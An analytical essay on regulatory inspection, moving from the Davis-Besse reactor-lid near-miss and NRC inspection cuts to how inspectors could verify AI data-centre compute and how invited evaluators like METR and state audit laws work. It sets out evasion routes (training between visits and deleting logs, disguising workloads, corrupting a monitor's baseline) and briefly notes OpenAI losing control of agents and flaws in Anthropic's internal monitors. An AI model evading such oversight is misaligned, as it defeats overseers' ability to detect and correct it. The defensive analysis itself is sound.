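Davis-Besse is a reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio that FirstEnergy owned at the time. Its core sits in a steel vessel full of water under high pressure. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat through carbon steel if it leaks and stays wet.

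In early March 2002, FirstEnergy's staff found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's lid. Acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the water. It wasn't designed to do so, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

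The corrosion had gone on for at least four years while resident inspectors were on site. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* and GAO describe the main signs that the agency had.

| Sign | What the NRC knew | Why it caused little alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leakage of cooling water | It rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998, and stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair | The legal limit was 1 gallon a minute, and a faulty valve explained much of the rise |
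| Acid on the air coolers | Staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | FirstEnergy had made the cleaning routine |
| Clogged air filters | Staff changed them as often as daily instead of monthly, and from 1999 found rust in them | FirstEnergy seemed to be looking hard for the cause |
| Rust-coloured acid on the lid | An employee said he showed an inspector photographs in 2000 | FirstEnergy planned to clean the lid before restarting |

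The inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have thought them important. He did not know what rust and boric acid together might mean. The task force found that the senior resident inspector had learned of the deposits on the lid but did not tell his supervisor or follow up.

Other information reached the regional office but did no good. A branch chief there recorded the clogged coolers and filters in his daily log for about three years and said he normally raised such issues at the regional staff meeting, but most senior managers did not remember hearing about them. Specialists who might have recognised the danger never received the information. The region was also busy with plants that seemed worse, and for about half of the three years to May 2000 it had no senior project engineer assigned to Davis-Besse.

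The grading system made matters worse. Davis-Besse received only green grades between April 2000 and the discovery of the hole, and its reputation as a good performer led to fewer inspections and questions. Also from 2000, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, so the leakage disappeared from their reports. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit.

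Anyone who looked at the lid could have recognised some of the evidence. In 2000, FirstEnergy's workers removed the cleaning equipment after one day, as scheduled, and left some of the acid behind. The company's quality auditors then relied on paperwork and praised the cleaning as thorough. A resident inspector had the right to look for himself, but he had to choose among hundreds of problem reports a month and had no reason to think this one mattered.

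The discovery began with inspections at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, which revealed dangerous cracks in the same kind of nozzle in spring 2001. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned shutdown on 31 March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

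GAO found this decision hard to defend. NRC staff had at first concluded that the plant failed four of the agency's five safety principles. The NRC itself estimated the added risk of core damage at 5.4 × 10^-5 a year, more than five times the level at which it would normally refuse a change to a plant's licence under its guidance. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by closing the plant to look. As at Silicon Valley Bank, the authorities had the power to act on a suspicion but waited for more certainty.

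### What the NRC changed, and what it is now cutting

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC required owners to examine reactor lids more thoroughly, taught its inspectors about boric acid and revised its guidance on following up known problems. It rejected GAO's proposals for specific guidance on when to shut down a plant and for a way to detect early signs of declining safety. The NRC thought the proposal on early signs would draw it into managing plants, which is the owner's job.

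The NRC's power over a plant's owner comes from the licence. Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. At the maximum fine in 2004, a single violation would have had to last more than 14 years to bring fines of that size.

On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved changes that, with earlier ones, cut its standard inspection hours by 38%. A typical site with two reactors previously received 2,012 hours a year (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*), so a 38% cut would leave about 1,250. The industry's lobby group, NEI, gives a similar figure of over 1,200 in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*. Security inspections fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170 (American Nuclear Society, 2026, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*). Every plant keeps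 its two residents, who will take over some work from visiting specialists. The NRC will do some other inspections remotely.

King justifies the cuts with the industry's record. Events that could have led to core damage have fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. The number of findings and indicators worse than green has fallen by about 70%, though partly because the NRC changed some thresholds. This is good evidence that plants have become safer, but the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year, so the record can't show what will happen at 1,250 hours. The count of findings is also the weakest of the three measures, because it depends on what inspectors notice.

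Two of the changes look risky in light of Davis-Besse. A specialist team will now check only once every three years how well each owner fixes its own problems, and the team will lose two members, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). The task force had noted a gap of about two and a half years between such inspections at Davis-Besse, which is shorter than the new normal interval. The NRC will also document fewer findings of very low significance, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, and the leakage at Davis-Besse had looked insignificant for years. Residents will still read owners' problem reports, which should help. The Commission has ordered a review of the combined effects and may restore inspections if safety declines significantly, but fewer hours of inspection will make a decline harder to spot.

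### Evidence from randomly chosen inspections

Nobody has randomly assigned resident inspectors to some nuclear plants and not others, so their effect on safety is unknown. The best causal evidence on inspection comes from ordinary workplaces. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

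Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close. Random selection matters because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, which can make inspected firms look more dangerous than the rest. Firms might have reported fewer of their injuries after an inspection, but minor injuries are the easiest to leave out, so the large fall in cost suggests that serious injuries became rarer too.

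The study supports occasional inspections of common, visible hazards. It doesn't show how much surprise matters, because it had no comparison group that received advance warning. It also can't tell us much about disasters. Suppose researchers followed all 818 workplaces for five years, and each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a disaster every year, which is close to the official estimate for core damage at Davis-Besse before anyone knew about the cracks. The expected number of disasters would be

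818 × 5 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.2.

Most likely there would be none in either group, whether or not the inspections worked.

A regulator could count near misses instead, as the NRC does with events that could have led to core damage. AI companies may have enough near misses for a useful trial, judging by how often OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. But the regulator would need to count them in a way that did not depend on the inspections, because inspectors usually find more when they look more closely.

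### Would a resident inspector help at an AI data centre?

A nuclear inspector walks through the building that contains the hazard. An AI model also runs on machines in a particular building, but the engineers who control it may work hundreds of miles away, and the harm may occur on another company's computers, as it did at Hugging Face. An inspector at a data centre would be more useful for protecting a model's weights from theft, by checking the locks, the visitor records and any unfamiliar device plugged into a server.

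Nuclear inspectors also have known safety limits to check against, while AI models have no accepted equivalent. If companies had to declare their chips and training compute, inspectors would at least have figures to compare with what they found. But a plant can be within a legal limit and still be unsafe. The leak that nearly caused a disaster at Davis-Besse was far below the limit.

Data centres are most like reactors in what an inspector can check by looking at the equipment. A company would struggle to hide an extra hall, or the cables and cooling for 20,000 undeclared chips, from an inspector who can open every door. But inspectors would need measurements to establish what the chips are doing.

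Resident inspectors also learn from the people around them, who at a nuclear plant include the reactor operators. At a data centre, those people would mostly be technicians, guards and contractors, who have weak whistleblower protection and might welcome an official they could talk to in private. The researchers who know what a model can do usually work in an office elsewhere, so an inspector who wanted to understand the model would learn more by working there.

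Finally, a reactor stays where it is, while a company can move computing work between buildings. Two residents at each of a developer's 20 sites would mean 40 officials, many of whom would spend their days watching people replace broken chips. Suppose instead that two small teams each visited one site a week, chosen independently and at random. Over a 13-week training run, the chance that at least one team visited a particular site would be

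1 − (19/20)^26 ≈ 74%.

That would take perhaps four people instead of 40, provided they had the same right as nuclear inspectors to arrive unannounced. It would work only for sites on the regulator's list.

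## What an inspector could check in an AI data centre

Suppose a regulator with a right of entry sends a team to a data centre that an AI company runs for itself. The company has declared that the site holds 100,000 chips and listed the jobs they have run since the last visit. The team has to check whether the declaration is true and complete.

Most research on this problem concerns treaties between rival states, but the steps are much the same for a domestic regulator. Baker and colleagues divide the work into four tasks:

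- confirm that the company really ran the jobs it declared;
- confirm that those jobs followed the rules;
- rule out undeclared jobs in data centres that the regulator knows about;
- rule out data centres that it does not know about.

A company that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the regulator does worst, so doing the other three well adds little. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure things like electric current, staff interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks.

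*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon many of these techniques could be ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 of them into groups ranging from currently deployable to speculative. Physical inspection is in the most mature group, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The table breaks a visit into steps.

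| Step | What it would show | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the building and its power supply | Whether the site matches its plans, and the most chips it could run | Yes |
| Check a sample of chips | Whether the declared chips are there | Yes |
| Trace the network | Whether the chips could train one large model together | Yes |
| Read the usage logs | What the company recorded its chips doing | Yes, but the company's own software writes the logs |
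| Compare declared work with capacity | Whether there was room for a hidden job | Roughly; a precise answer needs research |
| Interview staff | Whether their accounts match the declaration | Yes |

### The building and its power supply

The team would first walk through the site to check it against its plans. International nuclear inspectors start this while a plant is under construction, so that nobody can build a hidden room. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

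The power supply limits how many chips the building can run. An H100 and its share of the server need about 1.3 kilowatts before cooling, so 100,000 of them need 130 megawatts. If a company declares 100,000 H100s but its servers are drawing 200 megawatts, the other 70 megawatts could be running about 54,000 undeclared chips.

Inspectors have to find every source of power, because a meter on the grid connection misses generators on the site. In August 2026, thermal drone footage showed at least 45 of 62 gas generators running at a partly finished AI data centre in New Jersey, according to Engadget's *Microsoft-backed AI data center has been accused of violating federal law* (2026). The state's environmental regulator had not issued permits for any of them. Journalists obtained this evidence without entering the building, so a regulator could check some of a site's power supply the same way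 between visits.

Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as deployable now, but notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

### Counting and identifying chips

Scher and Thiergart rate checking chip counts and serial numbers as highly feasible within a year, because it requires access but no new technology.

Inspectors would not have to examine all 100,000 chips. Suppose a fraction d of the entries on the company's list are wrong, because the chip is missing or is a different model. If the team checks n entries at random, its chance of finding at least one error is about

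1 − (1 − d)^n.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong entry, the team needs 299 checks if 1% of the entries are wrong, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site. At two minutes a chip, two inspectors could do 299 checks in five hours and 2,995 in about 50.

The team could easily spoil this calculation by trying to save time. H100s usually sit eight to a server, so inspectors who checked whole servers would get their 299 chips from only 38 of them. If the wrong entries also filled whole servers, the chance of finding one would fall to

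1 − 0.99^38 ≈ 32%.

The team should also pick racks at random on the floor and check whether their chips are on the company's list, because a sample drawn from the list cannot reveal chips that are missing from it. Financial auditors do the same with stock in a warehouse.

Chip makers can help inspectors identify chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software verifies the identity and location of more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install the software for use in US export inspections. The company also plans physical checks after delivery.

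The location check is too coarse to replace a visit. It is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The check may therefore detect that a chip has left the country, but not that it has moved to an undeclared hall nearby.

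Google designs many of its own chips, so if it were inspected, it would be vouching for the identifiers on those chips itself. A regulator could avoid this by collecting serial numbers directly from the factories. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips.

### Tracing the network

Training a large model requires fast connections between the chips. Inspectors can trace the cables and switches and compare them with the layout the company declared. A site with 100,000 chips on one fast network could use them together to train a frontier model, whereas the same chips in small groups with slow links between them would be much less useful for training, though they could still answer customers' questions.

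Scher and Thiergart propose turning this into a rule for data centres that are not supposed to train large models. Each group, or pod, might contain 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow link to everything else. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement in person and with cameras, without seeing any code. However, a link slow enough to hinder training might also be too slow for a service that handles images or video.

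It might not work for long either. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving.

Inspectors could learn from the layout what the chips could do together, but they would need to see the traffic to learn more. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that takes a cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a cluster. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint, demand the data behind it and have a secure facility check that data. This is meant to stop a company from getting the results of an undeclared job out of the building unnoticed. The device is still a design, and the researchers estimate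 that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration version.

Taps between individual chips would reveal more about each job, but Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all the traffic between them would require redesigning some of the hardware around the chips.

### Reading the logs

A data centre's scheduling software records who started each job, which chips it used and how long it ran. Inspectors who have access can read these logs today, but the company controls the software that writes them. An operator could also falsify the readings that chips report about themselves, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

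The team therefore needs a second record that is harder for the company to alter. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that power each server, with the meters housed in tamper-evident cases and watched by cameras. The meters would at least record how many hours each server was busy.

How long the records last matters as much as how often inspectors come. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 chips capable of 10^15 operations per second perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

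4 × 10^19 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

They pass 10^26, the main American threshold, in about 29 days. A company could start a training run the day after a quarterly visit, finish it within a month and delete the logs two months before the inspectors returned. The inspectors would find the same chips in the same racks, so an accurate count would not reveal the run. Requiring the company to keep its logs between visits, with a copy of the meter readings in sealed equipment, would do more to close this gap than a few extra visits.

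### Adding up the declared work

With reliable records, the team can attempt compute accounting. Suppose the company declares jobs that required 2.6 × 10^26 operations over the 90 days. Whether the inspectors conclude that some computation is missing from that total depends on how much of the chips' capacity they think was used.

| Assumed share of peak speed | What the chips could have done | Unexplained operations |
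|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2.6 × 10^26 | Almost none |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

At 34% the declaration looks complete, but at 50% the chips could also have done an undeclared training run above the American threshold. All three rates are plausible. Baker and colleagues report that training runs commonly reach about 50%, but the rate for AI jobs in general varies from below 1% to around 90%. Chips also sometimes repeat a calculation because that is faster than fetching the stored result, so they can perform more operations than the job strictly needs.

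Baker and colleagues set out three ways to make the comparison:

- *Assume efficiency.* Inspectors count the hours for which chips were busy and assume that each declared job ran about as fast as it could have. Any hours left over need an explanation.
- *Estimate the total.* Inspectors use power and other measurements to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and compare the result with the declared jobs.
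- *Match the pattern.* Each kind of job has a characteristic pattern of power use and data traffic. Inspectors check that the pattern they measured fits the job the company declared.

The simplest method is to assume the company computes efficiently, but this penalises an honest company with slow software, because its wasted hours look like hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what similar jobs achieve in practice, and giving companies technical help to reach that level. If a gap remains, they say the regulator should ask for clarification, then investigate, and only then consider a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. That seems sensible, since a gap of 0.5 × 10^26 could easily be waste.

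None of the three methods works if a declared job never happened, because a fictitious job can account for the hours of a real one. One remedy is to rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared job on separate, secure machines and compare the results. This could take a while. Rerunning 1% of a training run of 10^26 operations on 1,000 chips of the same kind, at 40% of their peak speed, would take

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

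or another 29 days. It also requires access to the company's code. Scher and Thiergart call the secure facility it needs "a tall order", and Ansari places such proofs of training among the techniques that still need research.

### Measuring the chips from outside

Several experiments published in autumn 2026 tested whether electrical measurements can reveal what a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current during training and use of 17 language models and during 25 other tasks. From five seconds of recording, their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

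They then disguised the training in four ways. After being trained on some disguises, the software caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three methods it had not seen. It caught 48–88% of the training hidden by the fourth, depending on the model, and another test raised that to at least 98%. All the disguises slowed training, by 28–69%, so even an imperfect detector makes cheating more expensive.

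*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, because it is hard to anticipate every way of disguising undeclared work. In a day-long test on one H200 GPU, the software detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

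One alarm is not enough to estimate a rate. But if each of 100,000 chips gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They might do better to respond only when thousands of connected chips gave alarms at the same time, which a large training run would presumably cause.

The method also depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording can cause constant alarms, which reveal the problem, but if the company corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and later test the monitor with known training, though Kimpson found that this test exposes only some silent failures.

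Identifying the kind of job is easier than measuring its size. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could not rule out. In the worst case, this exceeded the machine's entire declared capacity. The calculation is deliberately cautious, because it assumes that every uncertainty helps the cheat at the same time.

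When the inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the strictest conditions, the bound fell to 5.9% of capacity. If that figure held for the 100,000-chip site, a hidden job could perform up to 5.9 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, it would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 20 days and the American threshold of 10^26 in about 196 days. Quarterly checks of this quality could therefore miss a job that passed the European threshold between two visits, or one that passed the American threshold by running for a little over two quarters.

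None of these studies measured a working data centre with thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a single meter for a whole facility. This would need far less equipment, but the power supplies and energy storage between the chips and the meter can filter out part of the signal.

### Interviewing staff

Inspectors can interview staff without any new technology. They can learn things even from staff who would not choose to become whistleblowers, by comparing their answers with each other and with the records. An electrician might mention a hall that is missing from the plans, or a technician might recall replacing chips in a building that was supposedly empty.

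Inspectors would not have many people to interview at the site. A few companies told a US Senate inquiry that they create about one permanent job per megawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*. At that rate, this site might have 150 to 200 permanent staff, and a team could interview most of them over several visits. More people build the models, and they usually work elsewhere. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models.

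A small, loyal group could defeat interviews, as it could a whistleblower scheme. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, which governments could abuse. The strongest argument for interviews is that they support the other checks. A company that falsified its meters would need help from people who understood them, and each of those people would have to lie to an inspector.

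### What the chips do not reveal

An inspector could complete all these steps and still know very little about the company's models. Two companies can use the same number of operations and produce models of very different ability, because one has better data or methods. A developer can also improve a model after its main training run. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and that letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable without further training.

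Inspectors can learn even less about safety testing from the hardware. A test may use a few dozen chips for an afternoon, and inspectors cannot tell from a power reading whether the model passed. Internal use is just as hard to detect, because a chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the question comes from a customer or from an engineer designing the company's next model. To learn about internal use, inspectors would need to check records of who can use the model and which systems it can change, and interview the people who work with it.

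Access to the code would let inspectors confirm what kind of job had run and calculate how many operations it needed. The code could also show which data the company had used and whether the job included a test the company had promised. Access to the model's weights would let inspectors run their own tests and check that the model the company had tested was the one its staff were using, which a test report alone cannot prove.

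Even full access would not settle whether a model is safe. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing models is still immature, so officials might use an unsuitable test even if they have the right model.

### Protecting the company's secrets

Giving inspectors more access puts more of the company's sensitive information at risk. Baker and colleagues consider a list of a company's chips much less sensitive than a record of their use, which may contain the weights, training data and code. Anyone who stole the weights would have a working copy of the model without paying to train it.

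Even an electricity reading can be sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks. The detailed readings should therefore stay in the building, where inspectors could examine them with the company's staff present.

Sensors raise a similar worry, because a government could hide spying equipment in them. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, published design and that the company may take apart a random sample of the sensors.

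One proposal for inspecting code and weights is a small "trusted cluster". The regulator would supply and operate the machines so it could trust the results. The company would control everything that left the room, possibly allowing out only a verdict of pass or fail. This would protect the company well, but officials would need to see more before they could explain a fail.

Confidential computing is meant to do the same thing inside a chip. Both sides approve a program in advance, the chip runs it on encrypted data, and each side sees only the agreed result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried this on H100s, but only with small systems not in commercial use. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that the technology did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, which rules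 out checking a whole frontier training run.

Security features in chips also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's, and 55 flaws that became known in Intel and AMD products in 2024. They think separate devices would be easier to secure, since engineers can design them for that purpose alone and attach them to existing chips.

### Sites that are not on the list

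A company can avoid inspection by using a building the regulator does not know about. Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks 96 of the largest, 76 of them operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). But the list does not cover every data centre, and a company could divide its chips among smaller buildings to avoid attention.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them with no AI chips, while all advanced chips come from a few factories. They think that searching for secret sites may work when the concern is sites with more than 50,000 chips, but not as the main safeguard.

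*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would compare declared clusters with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. If the records showed that a company had bought 600,000 chips but inspectors could find only 520,000, it would have to account for the other 80,000. A registry of chip owners and locations would show whether the company had sold or scrapped them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in under a year.

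Sales records miss chips that change hands illegally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An American developer has little need for smugglers because it can buy chips openly, and the seller's records will list it as the buyer. Checking a company's chips against sales records should therefore work better for a domestic regulator than under a treaty, provided the check also covers chips the company designs for itself.

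### How close is the strongest form of inspection?

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. At each higher level, auditors take less on trust. The table gives their January 2026 estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Evidence about compute | Could auditors detect an undisclosed training run? | Cost | When it might be ready |
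|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's own statements | No | $300,000–600,000 per audit | Already in use |
| AAL-2 | Records of how the company allocated its compute | No | $1 million or more per audit | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic proof | Yes, if it was large | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
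| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Yes, even if it was fairly small | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues call the top two levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Early 2027 now looks optimistic for AAL-3, because the latest experiments with electrical measurements still used one chip at a time. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, also concluded on 1 December that the tools were not ready to deploy.

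A regulator could carry out only part of AAL-4 now. Given the legal power, officials could arrive at short notice, count chips and question staff. They could not yet prove that a set of logs was complete, or that nobody had tampered with the chips that produced it. The chip-level techniques will take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would need 18 months to four years of development, and then another four years to become widespread.

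Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At an assumed $300 each, a sensor for every chip at the 100,000-chip site would cost $30 million. That would add 1% to the $3 billion cost of the chips, at the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100. Making and installing the sensors would take time, since covering every AI chip would require millions of them. Using one sensor per rack would be quicker but less precise.

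A domestic regulator may not need the highest level, AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues designed with rival governments in mind, because a government has far more ways to cheat than a company does. Ansari expects companies to attack software more than chips, and argues that equipment need not be tamper-proof if tampering costs more than complying.

Scher and Thiergart stress that access can also make up for some of the missing technology. Officials who could read a suspicious job's code and stay in the building while it ran would have much less need to infer its purpose from the electricity supply.

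## Auditors and evaluators that AI companies invite in

Since October 2026, six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, have had office space, laptops and internal access at Anthropic. They can do some of what a government inspector would do in the company's offices, but Anthropic chose them and no law required it to let them in.

### Amodei's pledge

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the plan on 12 September 2026. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned that week and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that former colleagues echoed the warning and that it led to the loudest calls yet for the US government to step in.

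Amodei promised outside evaluators desks, access badges and a view of Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings about risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's editorial control, and disclose what access the company had refused them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support within hours. Ough thinks the plan may last because it could discourage legislators from intervening, but recalls that OpenAI dissolved a safety unit within a year of announcing it in 2023.

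Under a voluntary scheme, a company can choose which outsiders to be open with. Three days before the pledge, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A week earlier, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that the company had withheld logs of its models' cybersecurity incidents and had not fully answered most of his questions.

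### What METR can see and publish

Anthropic published the terms of METR's access on 15 October. METR's team has roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (internal design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld information.

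Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow studies and need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

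Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This encouragement is valuable because OpenAI had dismissed three researchers two weeks earlier in a dispute partly about their contacts with outside evaluators. It gives Anthropic's employees less reason to fear that the company will treat an answer to METR as a leak, at least if they don't discuss architecture.

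That exclusion could make it harder to check compute. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses to process each word or part of a word, and D is the number of words and parts of words in its training. A model with an N of 10^12 and a D of 2 × 10^13 would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the main American threshold. If Anthropic treats N as part of the architecture, METR cannot make this calculation and must rely on chip logs or the company's own figure.

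The team of six is also small. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in the largest banks, but the New York Fed assigned about 20 people to each of its largest firms. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

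Krell is probably right that six people can't cover the whole company, but small teams have found faults. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI.

Invited reviewers can also disagree with the company that invites them. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, but Anthropic was not obliged to act on that conclusion.

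METR has some financial independence. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, nearly seven times New York's budget for the RAISE Act. But it uses companies' models for free and depends on their invitations, as it did at OpenAI.

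Wills's warning that spies might target officials with access applies to evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

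- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

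The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House said the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same January date (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

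A company could meet the deadline by hiring a weak auditor on 31 December. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The accord's four commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), do not define independence, guarantee the auditor any access or require anyone to publish the results.

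The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest owners of AI data centres, are not among the six signatories.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to make audits compulsory, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) otherwise resembles the California and New York laws. From 1 January 2028 every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and reports. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the field about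 a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

The company selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety but does not need a licence. The Act does not stop a company from switching to a more agreeable auditor after a critical report.

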